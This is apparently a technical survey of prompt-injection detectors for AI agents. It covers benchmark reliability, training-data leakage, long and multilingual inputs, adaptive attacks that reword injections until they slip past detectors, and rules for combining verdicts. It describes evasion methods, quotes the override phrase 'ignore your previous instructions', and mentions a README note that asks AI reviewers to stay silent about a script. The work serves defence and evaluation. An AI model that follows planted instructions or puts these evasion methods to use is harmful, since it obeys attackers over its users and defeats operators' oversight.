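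Rankings are much more stable within one benchmark. Liu repeated the AgentDojo test with five other attack templates, and the six best detectors kept the same order. Across all fifteen detectors, the correlation between the two AgentDojo rankings is about 0.85. This was a fairly easy test of stability, since two of the five templates are variants of one he had already used. Still, the result suggests caution about claims that a detector handles "unseen attacks" when those attacks come from the same benchmark.

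A few detectors did reasonably well on both agent benchmarks. Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender caught over 70% of the injections on each, and the two PromptGuard 2 models caught 58–69%. Wolf Defender's score is harder to interpret because its developers evaluated it on material derived from AgentDojo and have not published its training data.

### What the detectors had seen in training

Liu then checked whether the training data explained these results. Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs publish enough for an audit. He searched PIGuard's training set for the opening characters of every BIPIA attack and every clean BIPIA document, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters. This search finds only exact copies, so it understates the overlap.

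BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's training set contains 65 of the 75 text attacks and 6 of the 50 code attacks from the training half, and none from the test half. It also contains 31% of BIPIA's clean emails. PIGuard trained on 1,116 BIPIA inputs in total, most of them complete emails or code answers like those it was later tested on.

PIGuard's score of 95.1% in the table is a poor guide to how it will do elsewhere, because the test was very similar to its training. The attacks in the training and test halves came from the same generator, and both Liu and PIGuard's developers inserted them into the same kinds of document. Testing this way is normal practice in machine learning. Memorised attacks do not account for the high score, since it covers only attacks from the test half, and adding the training half raises it only to 97.9%.

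PIGuard's training set also includes 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts that pair the attack with a generic task, with no tool output around them. Liu's τ-bench test allows a more controlled comparison of attacks PIGuard had and had not trained on, because all 62 appear inside product names. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs carrying an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those carrying one it had not.

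Liu infers that the form of the training inputs matters more than the attack strings. The comparison supports part of this, but it is small. Only nine of the 62 attacks were new to PIGuard, and if the 584 injected outputs are spread evenly over the attacks, about 85 contained a new one. Even if each output counts as independent evidence, the data are compatible with prior exposure raising the detection rate by up to eight percentage points. The nine new attacks also come from the same collection as the other 53 and probably resemble them. Training on the 53 could therefore have helped PIGuard equally with all 62, and the comparison would not show it.

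Horizon-Labs's developers trained it partly on five public datasets of injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in those datasets, yet Horizon-Labs leads on both agent benchmarks. The training data may not be the only reason, because Horizon-Labs also differs from PIGuard in size, age and the length of text it can read.

Training on agent inputs does not guarantee good detection. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent inputs, but it catches only 20.1% of attacks on AgentDojo, while Prismor, trained on ordinary prompts, catches 72.2%. Liu's explanation for Prismor's result is that AgentDojo's templates are addressed directly to the model ("ignore your previous instructions"), much like a user's direct attack, while InjecAgent's attacks are not. If this plausible explanation is right, detection depends on the style of the attack as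 well as the form of the text around it. The safest reading is that an exact match with a known attack helps little, and that a detector does best when the whole input, including the attack, resembles its training data.

### Holding out whole datasets

In a paper for an ICLR 2026 workshop, Fomin studied the same problem without relying on developers to publish their training data. Fomin trained probes on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 samples, which include jailbreaks, harmful requests, indirect injections and harmless text.

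The usual test, cross-validation, mixes all the datasets together, trains on four fifths of the samples and tests on the remaining fifth, then repeats this until every sample has been in the test set. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.996 this way, meaning it ranked an attack below a harmless text in about 4 of every 1,000 pairs. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains the probe on every dataset except one, tests it on that one and repeats this for each dataset. Under this test the AUC fell to 0.912, or about 88 misranked pairs in every 1,000. Cross-validation had therefore inflated this probe's AUC by 8.4 percentage points, and the inflation ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four models.

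In cross-validation, a probe can score well by recognising which dataset a text came from. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so for these, knowing the source is enough to classify the text correctly. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the source dataset from the same activations, and it was right 89.1% of the time. Single-class datasets don't fully explain the accuracy gap, which averages 12.5 points across five of the mixed datasets.

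It also isn't clear how to fix this. Fomin identified 14 features in the model's activations that predicted attacks only when particular datasets were in the training data. Removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. Seven standard methods for improving transfer changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The probe's performance also depended on the model, as it caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

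In a side experiment directly relevant to tool outputs, Fomin left one of the three datasets that contain indirect injections out of training and tested the probe on it. Accuracy averaged 62.3%. When Fomin also left out the other two, it fell only to 61.6%. Training on two datasets of indirect injections therefore hardly improved the probe's accuracy on a third, which fits Liu's finding that success on BIPIA doesn't carry over to agent benchmarks.

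Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, identify an even simpler shortcut. In the standard test for injection probes, a text's length and position in the conversation are enough on their own for an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98. When they added matched harmless examples to the training data, including the same conversations without the injection, false alarms on injection-free conversations fell from 41–80% to 4–27% across six models. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the new probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, up from 91%. Because nothing else changed, this is better evidence than Liu's that the make-up of the training data matters. These results are for applications the probes had trained on. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but detection depended on the model and on how the threshold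 was set.

### How harmless text hides an injection

To study what lowers a detector's score, *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested ProtectAI v2 and the two PromptGuard 2 models. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless user prompts, then used the same thresholds to screen BIPIA documents with an instruction added at the end. When the instruction told the LLM to change its answer, for example by encoding it or replacing words with emoji, the detectors missed 69%, 69% and 97% of the attacks. They missed at most 14% of jailbreak prompts, which are close to what their developers built them to catch.

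The missed attacks had average scores between about 0.001 and 0.007, where 1 means an attack is certain, so sending borderline cases to a person for review would not catch them. Even when Biswas reset the thresholds to flag 1% of the harmless documents, the detectors missed at least 96% of these attacks.

To find the cause, he scored the same plainly worded instructions alone and inside a document. ProtectAI v2's average score fell from 0.523 to 0.070. The document's harmless content lowered the score, not the added length. Surrounding the instructions with 600 characters of coherent text gave a score of 0.007, while 600 characters of neutral padding gave 0.600. This also helps explain why ProtectAI v2's AUC on BIPIA in Liu's study is only 0.32, which means it usually scores an injected input below a harmless one.

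PromptGuard 2, by contrast, scored the plainly worded instructions at or below 0.05 on average, with or without a document. It missed some of these because it is intended to detect only explicit jailbreak techniques.

Truncation cannot explain the misses in Biswas's study, because no input was longer than 206 tokens. However, he reports a median length of 19 tokens, which is surprisingly short for an email or table with an instruction attached. His results may not hold for longer documents.

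In a test of whether the missed attacks worked, two small Qwen models with no other defence followed about two in five of the injections. The rate was similar for injections the detectors caught and those they missed, so the detectors were not just missing weak attacks.

### Misses by the attacker's goal

Liu broke down the BIPIA results by the attacker's goal. Task-irrelevant injections, which are requests for an unrelated chore, were the hardest to catch. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA inputs, caught 93% of them. PromptGuard 1 caught 39%, and no other method caught more than 20%.

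The methods differed on the remaining goals. Sheltron caught 87% of task-relevant injections (those that change the answer) but only 16% of injections that planted active attacks in code. The Qwen judge caught 1% of the task-relevant injections and 61% of the active code attacks. An overall detection rate therefore depends partly on how many attacks of each kind the benchmark includes.

It is debatable whether a task-irrelevant miss is an error. Biswas removed BIPIA's requests to recommend a book or summarise a report, because a detector that gives them low scores is arguably right. Such requests do little damage, and similar sentences appear in many honest emails. But an agent that recommends a book because of an instruction in a stranger's calendar entry has still obeyed the wrong person. An operator who only wants to prevent harmful actions can reasonably give these misses less weight.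 However, they don't explain the poor results in general, since every attack goal in AgentDojo is an action, and Biswas still found high miss rates after removing the harmless requests.

The agent's response to an injection also affects how easy the attack is to detect in a finished session. *DriftNet* (2026) compares a simple classifier that uses surface features of the text with a model trained on the sequence of the agent's steps. The text classifier caught 90.2% of sessions in which the attacker took over completely, but only 11.1% of partial takeovers and 17.1% of sessions in which the agent acted on the injection later. The sequence model caught at least 93% of each kind. Both models were trained on data from the same source as the test data, so the gap between them is more informative than the absolute rates.

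### Telling the detector what the user asked for

Liu's two judges, which received the user's request with each tool output, caught 54–78% of the injections on the agent benchmarks at a 1% false-positive rate, more than most of the small detectors but fewer than the best ones. The Llama judge caught 55.3% on AgentDojo. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this result, because the judge's training data ends six months before the benchmark's release. The estimate is imprecise, however, with a 95% interval from 26.6% to 75.2%, because a few harmless outputs with high scores determine the threshold.

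These results do not show how much seeing the user's request helped the judges. Liu used a single prompt and did not run the judges without the request, so the judges' advantage over many small classifiers could come from their larger size. Biswas tested the same Qwen model as a judge without the user's request. It missed 80.5% of the injections that tried to change the protected model's answer, but its AUC on them was 0.909. Its scores mostly ranked these attacks above harmless documents, but the threshold, which had been set on user prompts, was too high. Liu's judge had the request and a threshold set on BIPIA, yet it caught only 1% of that kind of injection. Liu's prompt asked about actions and tasks the user had not requested, and a demand to answer in code may not count as either, so the wording of the prompt may matter more here than access to the request.

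Giving the request to Sheltron, a small classifier, raised its false alarms and reduced detection. At a 1% false-positive rate, the share of injections it caught fell from 20.1% to 9.0% on AgentDojo and from 95.2% to 65.4% on τ-bench. Its AUC on AgentDojo nevertheless rose from 0.86 to 0.91, another case where AUC is misleading. This use of Sheltron is undocumented, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a classifier trained to use the request would perform.

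### Long documents

Tool outputs can be long documents. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on papers, résumés, code changes and email threads of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. (This is Yupei Liu, not the author of the replay study.) The attack was a planted note made to look as if it came from someone in authority, such as a conference committee. The table gives the range across the four document types for six of the detectors.

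| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Injected documents missed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI (DeBERTa) | 0% | 100% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |
| PromptGuard 1 | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |

The other three detectors flagged either every document or none. PromptGuard 2's result is striking because it flagged almost no harmless tool outputs in the replay study. Some of the misses may come from text being cut off before it reaches the detector, which would be a fault in the surrounding system.

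A detector can split a document into segments and flag the document if any segment looks suspicious. Liu and colleagues found that smaller segments reduced misses but caused more false alarms, and that no segment size gave a good balance. Each extra segment is another chance for a false alarm, so a detector that independently flags 1% of harmless segments will flag about 33% of harmless documents with 40 segments.

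The detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) scores overlapping windows of text and keeps the highest score, so longer documents tend to score higher. Its AUC fell only from 1.0000 on 20-word documents to 0.9978 on 2,000-word documents, but at a fixed threshold of 0.5 it flagged every harmless 2,000-word document. Raising the threshold with document length would fix much of this, although catching every injection at 2,000 words would still mean flagging 29.6% of the harmless documents.

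Neither test compares a detector's misses on short and long versions of the same documents while holding false alarms fixed. *MINE* (2026) would allow this comparison because it introduces 694 short passages and expanded versions that average about 4,000 words.

### Other languages and change over time

Most of the evidence on languages other than English concerns harmful requests and jailbreaks, not injections in tool outputs. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) compares 14 jailbreak detection methods and finds that most do well in English and much worse in languages with little training data. Judges built on GPT and Claude models are more stable across languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) likewise reports that in early tests its classifier missed translated harmful prompts far more often than English ones. The developers first translated only the harmful training examples, and the classifier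 then flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. They solved this by balancing harmful and harmless examples in each language.

The language of the user's request may also affect detectors that read it. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reviews guards that judge an agent's actions, including AlignmentCheck. The developers trained or evaluated all of these guards on English benchmarks, and none of the developers reports whether the verdict changes with the language of the request. An operator whose users or correspondents write in other languages would have to measure this separately.

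There is even less evidence on how detection changes over time. Biswas cites work in which deployed filters missed more attacks over months as the attacks changed. *BELLS-O* (2026) compares each system's results with those from a run about six months earlier, but the scoring and test settings changed in between, so a difference would not by itself show that a detector had got worse. A cleaner test would run the same detector each month on newly collected attacks and harmless tool outputs, with the threshold and scoring fixed.

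## Testing a detector against attackers who adapt

The miss rates above come from static attacks, which nobody had revised to get past the detector under test. A real attacker whose calendar invitation fails can reword it and send another. In an adaptive test, the tester imitates this by trying an injection, examining the result, changing the text and trying again. The attacker succeeds on a case if any version works within a set number of attempts.

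Static tests can badly overstate how safe a system is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke image-classifier defences published at leading conferences, and that most evaluations of LLM defences still reuse fixed lists of old attacks. A low ASR on such a list applies only to that list. For example, in *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) train an agent's own model to resist injections and report that the ASR on AgentDojo fell from 39.5% to 1.0% for one model. Their threat model covers only attacks written independently of the defended model, so an operator can't infer from the 1.0% how the model would do against an attacker who adapts.

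### What a tester has to fix

Two adaptive tests of the same detector can give very different results because each simulates a particular attacker. Attackers differ partly in their access to a model, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how a small change to the text would alter the output. At the two black-box levels, the attacker can only submit text, and receives either the model's scores or just its final output, such as a verdict. An attacker can have different levels of access to the detector and the agent. For example, anyone can download PromptGuard or PIGuard and study it in private, even if the agent it protects runs on a closed model.

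Knowing how a defence works also helps an attacker who has no access to its internals. The detector MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, and flags a tool output if the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, an automated search given no information about MELON succeeded in 76% of cases. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search a full description of MELON, it succeeded in 95%.

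The tester also decides what feedback the attacker receives after each attempt. Someone who sends a poisoned invitation may learn only whether the password email arrived. Nasr and colleagues gave their search much more, including the detector's verdict and confidence score. They justify this by saying they wanted to find out whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that can be broken with a day of computing on rented hardware isn't secure. That is a reasonable standard for a claim of robustness, but an operator choosing between two imperfect detectors may want to know which is harder to break.

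The number of attempts per case, or budget, is one measure of the attacker's effort. The tester has to say what counts as an attempt, because some attempts are riskier for the attacker than others. An attempt against the live agent may leave a flag in the operator's log, while an attempt against a private copy of the detector leaves no trace.

Finally, the tester needs to fix the attacker's goal and check success separately from the score that guides the attacker. An automated attacker learns to raise its score, which it can sometimes do without succeeding. In one experiment, Nasr and colleagues let an attacker choose both its text and the phrase it was trying to make the model print. It learned to repeat one string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. Its high score therefore didn't measure how well the defence worked, so the researchers checked the successful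 attacks by hand.

### How attackers revise an injection

In most adaptive attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes candidate texts, scores them, and uses the most promising ones to propose the next batch. Nasr and colleagues describe four ways of doing this.

- **Gradient-based optimisation** needs white-box access. A program calculates which replacements of single tokens would make the desired output more likely, and applies the best ones. The results are often gibberish. Nasr and colleagues consider these methods unreliable for language models, because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects.
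- **Reinforcement learning** trains a language model to write injections. In their version, the attacking model has five rounds per session to improve its text, with 32 sessions for each case. Training then adjusts its weights towards whatever scored well.
- **Model-driven search** leaves the attacking model's weights alone. The model receives earlier attempts with their scores and comments, and writes new ones. The program keeps a varied pool of candidates so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea. Their search had up to 800 queries per case.
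- **Human red teams** revise injections by hand. More than 500 people entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each submission.

The search and the competition shared 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search ran once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two.

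The share of human submissions that succeed is a poor measure of a detector. When PromptGuard screened the inputs of an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded, compared with 9.3% without a detector. The detector probably didn't help the attackers. The competition rewarded short attacks, so participants had a reason to keep submitting trimmed versions of one that already worked, and participants' skill levels may also have differed between the two conditions. A more useful measure is whether anyone succeeds within a given budget.

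### Passing the detector and moving the agent

An injection has to meet two conditions at once. If s(x) is the detector's score for a text x, t is the threshold, and G(x) is 1 when an agent that reads x carries out the attacker's goal, then the attack succeeds only if

s(x) < t and G(x) = 1

It isn't enough to measure the two conditions separately, by running candidates through the detector in one experiment and through an unprotected agent in another. The invented numbers below illustrate why. Each detector is tested on its own set of 100 candidates.

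| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that pass the detector | 60 | 60 |
| Candidates that move an unprotected agent | 50 | 50 |
| Candidates that do both | 12 | 45 |

The two detectors have the same values in the first two rows, but attacks on the system with detector B succeed almost four times as often. Multiplying the rates (60% × 50%) would predict 30 successes for both systems. From the separate rates alone, the tester could conclude only that the true number is between 10 and 50.

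A message vague enough to pass one detector may also be too vague for the agent to act on. But a message that resembles a routine office request might pass another detector and persuade the agent for the same reason. The tester therefore has to record whether each candidate message passes the detector and whether the agent acts on it.

Chen and colleagues had fifteen models classify attacked web pages and, in a separate call, carry out a user's task on the same pages. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged the page when asked to classify it. A test of the agent alone would count every case where the model followed the injection as a successful attack, although a detector built on the same model would have stopped about three quarters of them. These injections were static, however, and an attacker who receives feedback from the detector would concentrate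 on the remaining quarter.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, build both conditions into the quantity that their program minimises:

L = α · L_attack + (1 − α) · L_detect

L_attack is small when the agent is likely to call the attacker's chosen tool, and L_detect is small when the detector is likely to return a harmless verdict. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. When the detector and the agent divide text into tokens differently, the program can't optimise the sum directly, so it alternates between the two terms.

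### How detectors fared

Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences on 100 cases from InjecAgent, with agents built on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Every adaptive attack succeeded in more than half the cases. Three defences were detectors: ProtectAI's text classifier, a judge using the agent's own model, and a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. The other five changed the agent's prompt, paraphrased the outside content or retrained the model.

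The classifier flagged 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adapted attacks on the Vicuna agent and 10% of those on the Llama agent. The judge's detection rate fell to zero for both agents, from 34% with Vicuna and 72% with Llama. Zhan and colleagues set the perplexity filter's threshold just high enough to let all the original attacks through. The filter is meant to catch the gibberish that optimisation produces, and it flagged 65% of that. When they switched to a method that produces more natural text, the filter flagged 1%.

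These attackers had the weights of both the detector and the agent, and faced one defence at a time. Zhan and colleagues also didn't measure how the defences affect harmless tasks. Adapting an attack can make it better at manipulating the agent as well as at evading the detector. The original attacks succeeded in only 9% of cases against the Llama agent with no defence, so some of the increase to over 50% must come from a more persuasive injection. A tester has to run the adaptive attack both with and without the detector to isolate what the detector contributes.

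Nasr and colleagues tested five detectors this way. Their study covers twelve defences against jailbreaks and injections, six of which are detectors. The other six add instructions to the prompt or train the model. Attacks in the main experiments succeeded against those six in 95–100% of cases, although two of the prompt-based defences resisted more attacks when the agent ran on GPT-5 Mini. The table gives the results of the automated search for the five detectors they tested on AgentDojo. The attacks cover 80 cases, and the last column covers all 97 harmless tasks.

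| Detector | Static ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive ASR, GPT-5 Mini | Harmless tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and MELON stop every static attack, but the search still succeeds in 71% and 89% of cases, respectively. PromptGuard has little effect on either harmless tasks or the adaptive ASR. PIGuard resists best, but it makes the agent fail almost half the harmless tasks it would otherwise complete. This fits Liu's finding that PIGuard flags nearly a third of harmless AgentDojo outputs. Some of its resistance may come from flagging so much, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that the resistance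 would persist at a threshold with an acceptable false-positive rate.

GPT-5 Mini shows how a static test can fail completely. The static attack never succeeded against it, with any detector or with none, so that test could not have distinguished a good detector from a useless one. (ProtectAI's adaptive ASR of 81% is higher than the 75% with no detector partly because the two figures cover different cases. ProtectAI removed some of the secrets that attackers were meant to steal, and Nasr and colleagues excluded those cases.)

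The detectors did make the search somewhat longer. In successful searches with Gemini 2.5 Pro, they raised the median number of queries before the first success from 13 to between 20 and 46. Many successful injections were neither obviously harmful nor phrased as orders to override the user, so a detector could not flag them without also flagging many ordinary messages. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth using against unsophisticated attackers.

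The sixth detector, DataSentinel, asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection, and flags the text if the model fails. To succeed, an attacker's text must let that model repeat the key and still change what the main model does. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning met both conditions in every case, but the evaluation used simple text-classification tasks and no tools.

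### A detector in front of a browser agent

BrowseSafe-Adapt is the adaptive test that Chen and colleagues built on their collection of attacked web pages. It uses newer models and reports attack success at several budgets. Each case consists of a page, a user's task, an attacker's goal and a target agent. The first attempt uses the page's original injection. If it fails, one language model studies the record of the run to work out why, and another rewrites the injection. The rewriting model can change the injection's wording, format and position, but not the rest of the page or the user's task.

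The program resets the simulated environment before every attempt so earlier attempts can't affect later ones. It defines success before testing begins and checks the agent's answer, the state of the environment or both. To avoid repeatedly trying versions of one idea, it groups candidates by strategy and by the part of the goal they failed to achieve, and gives extra weight to groups it has tried less often.

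Chen and colleagues ran 1,024 tasks against each of seven agents, with up to 64 attempts per task. The original injections succeeded on 0.49–4.00% of tasks. Adapted injections succeeded on 30.66% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5 and between 78.81% and 95.41% for the other five agents. The attacker succeeded against all seven agents on 284 tasks.

Attacks on the two most resistant agents succeeded much more often when the goal was to change the agent's answer than when it was to change something in an application, such as a file or a message. The success rates were 40.57% and 7.90% for Claude Sonnet 5, and 81.43% and 28.52% for GPT-5.5. An agent's overall attack success rate (ASR) therefore depends on the mix of goals in the test, as does a detector's overall detection rate.

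None of these seven agents had a detector. Chen and colleagues repeated the attack on the same tasks against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with BrowseSafe-Guard screening its pages, as in their test of false alarms. The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections. But after 64 attempts, the attacker had succeeded on 84.18% of tasks, compared with 93.55% without the detector.

The detector was more useful against attackers who could make only a few attempts. Over eight attempts, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 78.91% to 60.35%, about twice the reduction over 64 attempts. The average number of attempts per task rose from 9.73 to 16.98, counting tasks the attacker never broke as 64 attempts. This delay helps mainly if someone notices the detector's flags on the failed attempts.

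The detector had let the page through in 848 of the 862 successful attacks. The other 14 succeeded even though the detector had blocked the page, in some cases because the attacker's goal was to disrupt the user's task. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something in an application, the agent also completed the user's task, so a user who checks only whether the task was done would miss most of these attacks.

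### How success grows with the number of attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so, as with the blocked-task rate,

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and a 63% chance within a hundred. A detector that looks excellent in a one-attempt test may therefore offer little protection against a persistent attacker.

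The table compares the measured ASR in the BrowseSafe-Adapt results with the ASR the formula predicts, using p from the first attempt.

| Attempts | No detector, predicted | No detector, measured | With detector, predicted | With detector, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 4.00% | – | 1.37% |
| 8 | 28% | 78.91% | 10% | 60.35% |
| 16 | 48% | – | 20% | 69.63% |
| 64 | 93% | 93.55% | 59% | 84.18% |

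The prediction is far too low at eight attempts. At 64 attempts without the detector, it is almost exactly right, but only because two violations of the independence assumption happen to cancel out.

They show up in the attacker's chance of success per attempt on tasks it has not yet broken. With the detector in place, this chance is 1.37% on the first attempt. The measured figures imply averages of about 12% over attempts 2 to 8, about 3% over attempts 9 to 16, and just over 1% after that.

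The early rise would be expected from an attacker who learns from failures, since each rewrite is better aimed than the original. The later fall probably happens because the easy tasks break early, leaving the hard ones. Suppose half the tasks are impossible to attack and the other half break with a probability of 10% per attempt. The average success rate on the first attempt is 5%, so the formula gives 96% success within 64 attempts, but the true figure can't exceed 50%.

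Attempts are also not independent when an attacker sends the same text repeatedly. A text classifier gives identical text the same score, so if it flags the first copy, it will flag the other 99. Repetition helps the attacker only if the text passes the classifier, since the agent may then follow it on some runs and not others. An operator should use the formula as a warning about one-attempt results and measure the ASR directly at the attempt budgets that matter.

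### Weak attackers and repeated attacks

A test can be weak even if the attacker has full knowledge of the defence. In *SIEVE*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) check an agent's proposed actions with fixed rules where possible and a judge for unclear cases. To test this defence against adaptive attacks, they had a language model rewrite each of 320 attacks. The model received the user's task, the attacker's goal, the judge's scoring policy and threshold, and a record of how SIEVE had handled the original attack. The attack success rate rose only from 5.94% (19 attacks) to 7.5% (24 attacks).

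However, the attacker could rewrite each injection only once and couldn't learn from the result. It also had to keep the injection in its original location and target the same action with the same main arguments. In BrowseSafe-Adapt, up to seven revisions per task raised the ASR against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite without a detector from 4.00% to 78.91%. Liang and colleagues call their test "one-shot" and limit their claim to this setting. SIEVE may well resist a persistent attacker better than the detectors above, but this experiment can't establish that. The 24 successes also may not include all of the original 19, so an attacker that could use either version of each injection might have done better.

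Larger budgets don't fully solve this problem. Nasr and colleagues argue that no experiment of this kind can prove a defence robust, because a failed attack may only mean that the tester chose a poor method or stopped too soon. However, one confirmed success within the agreed threat model is enough to refute a claim that the defence can't be broken.

The number of successful attacks can also mislead. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* describes a study in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. On 560 practice tasks with a small model, Qwen3-4B, PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with three methods they had not encountered. In the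 worst case for each, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection on 19 of 40 tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's on 11.

The researchers attribute this partly to repetition. A tool that finds a working trick tends to reuse it on task after task. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it by differences in wording, which an attacker can produce by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Thousands of successful attacks may therefore be versions of only a few techniques.

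This explanation is plausible but not settled. The 40 tasks are a small sample of cases where simple attacks had already succeeded, and the larger collection did worse in only three of the four set-ups. The researchers have not checked their automatic sorting of attacks by technique against human judgement, and they don't claim that repetition is the only cause. They retrained agents, not detectors, but the same risk applies to detectors because rewordings of one trick can fill both the training data and the test set.

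Their own system, PIPETTE, gives the attack tool an extra reward when a successful injection uses a new technique, then trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Off-the-shelf injections succeeded against the resulting agents in less than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The two tests used different tasks, so the difference between these figures doesn't measure the effect of adaptation alone.

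The study also shows why ASR should be reported alongside a measure of completed tasks. Under one attack, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE's training did, but the agent it protected completed only 16.19% of users' tasks, compared with 58.10% for PIPETTE's agent. Dhouib and colleagues make the same point about trained models, noting that a model that stops calling tools will have a low ASR but fail at its tasks.

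To apply the lesson about variety to a detector, a tester can sort successful injections by technique and report the ASR for each. Leaving whole techniques out of the training data, as Fomin did with whole datasets, would then show whether the detector can catch techniques it wasn't trained on.

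## Contradictory evidence: when signals about one output disagree

Since any single detector misses many injections, an operator may run two detectors on each tool output, or run one detector on several versions of it. The verdicts will sometimes conflict. Reading the text more closely can resolve some conflicts, but others depend on who wrote the text, which an attacker can lie about.

### What a detector can settle from the text

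If one detector flags a fake invitation in the user's calendar and another passes it, one is wrong, because both read the same text. One verdict is also wrong when a single detector flags the HTML version of a web page but passes the plain-text version, provided that both versions contain the injection. In either case, further analysis of the text may show which verdict is wrong. If the conversion to plain text removed the injection, both verdicts are correct, and the operator needs to know which version the agent will read.

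Suppose the invitation also includes a claim that the company's security team has approved its instructions. A detector can treat this claim as suspicious, because ordinary agendas don't need security approval. But it can't verify the claim from the invitation alone, since anyone able to write the instructions could also write the claim. The system has to consult a record the attacker can't alter, such as the sender's verified address or the security team's own list of approvals. *Canary*, a screening tool from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, addresses a similar case in software packages. A note in the README assures AI reviewers that an update is safe and asks them not to mention a script that the update adds. In that case, the detector can read the script instead of relying on the note.

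Two tools can also report incompatible facts. A calendar may list the auditors' meeting at two o'clock while an email puts it at four. Neither needs to contain an instruction, so a detector could correctly pass both. To choose between them, the agent needs to know who wrote each one, when they wrote it, and who has the authority to set meeting times. The agent can't just trust the most recent message, because an attacker can always send a later one.

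*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches some of this information to the text. The system labels each piece of content with its source type and a trust level, which is medium for user input and low for tool outputs. If a filter finds signs of an injection, the system changes the label to untrusted and checks the agent's next action more strictly. The starting level depends on the source alone, so a false claim of approval can't raise it. But the labels would not settle the meeting time, because the calendar and the email would both start at low. A calendar search also returns events by several authors, so the operator would need a record of origin for each event as well as for each tool.

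### Rules for combining two verdicts

Suppose two detectors each catch 70% of injections and flag 1% of harmless outputs, and their errors are independent. If the system blocks an output when either detector flags it, an injection gets through only when both miss it:

TPR = 1 − 0.3² = 91%
FPR = 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%

If the system blocks only when both flag the output, the figures are

TPR = 0.7² = 49%
FPR = 0.01² = 0.01%

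Blocking an output when either detector flags it would stop about 63% of harmless tasks with 50 outputs, according to the formula for blocked tasks, compared with about 40% for one detector. Blocking only when both flag it would stop about 0.5% of these tasks, but would let half the injections through.

When exactly one detector flags an output, the evidence favours an attack by about 21 to 1:

(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) / (2 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.42 / 0.0198 ≈ 21

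Yet if one output in 1,000 contains an injection, the probability of an attack is only about 2%. The table shows the expected counts for 100,000 outputs.

| Verdicts | Injected outputs, of 100 | Harmless outputs, of 99,900 | Share injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 49 | 10 | 83% |
| Exactly one flags | 42 | 1,978 | 2% |
| Neither flags | 9 | 97,912 | 0.009% |

If only one detector is used, an output it flags has about a 6.5% probability of containing an injection. A pass from a second detector lowers that to 2%, and a second flag raises it to 83%. Letting through every output on which the detectors disagree would miss 42 of the 100 injections. But a person reviewing those outputs would have to read about 48 for each injection, so a further automatic check is more practical.

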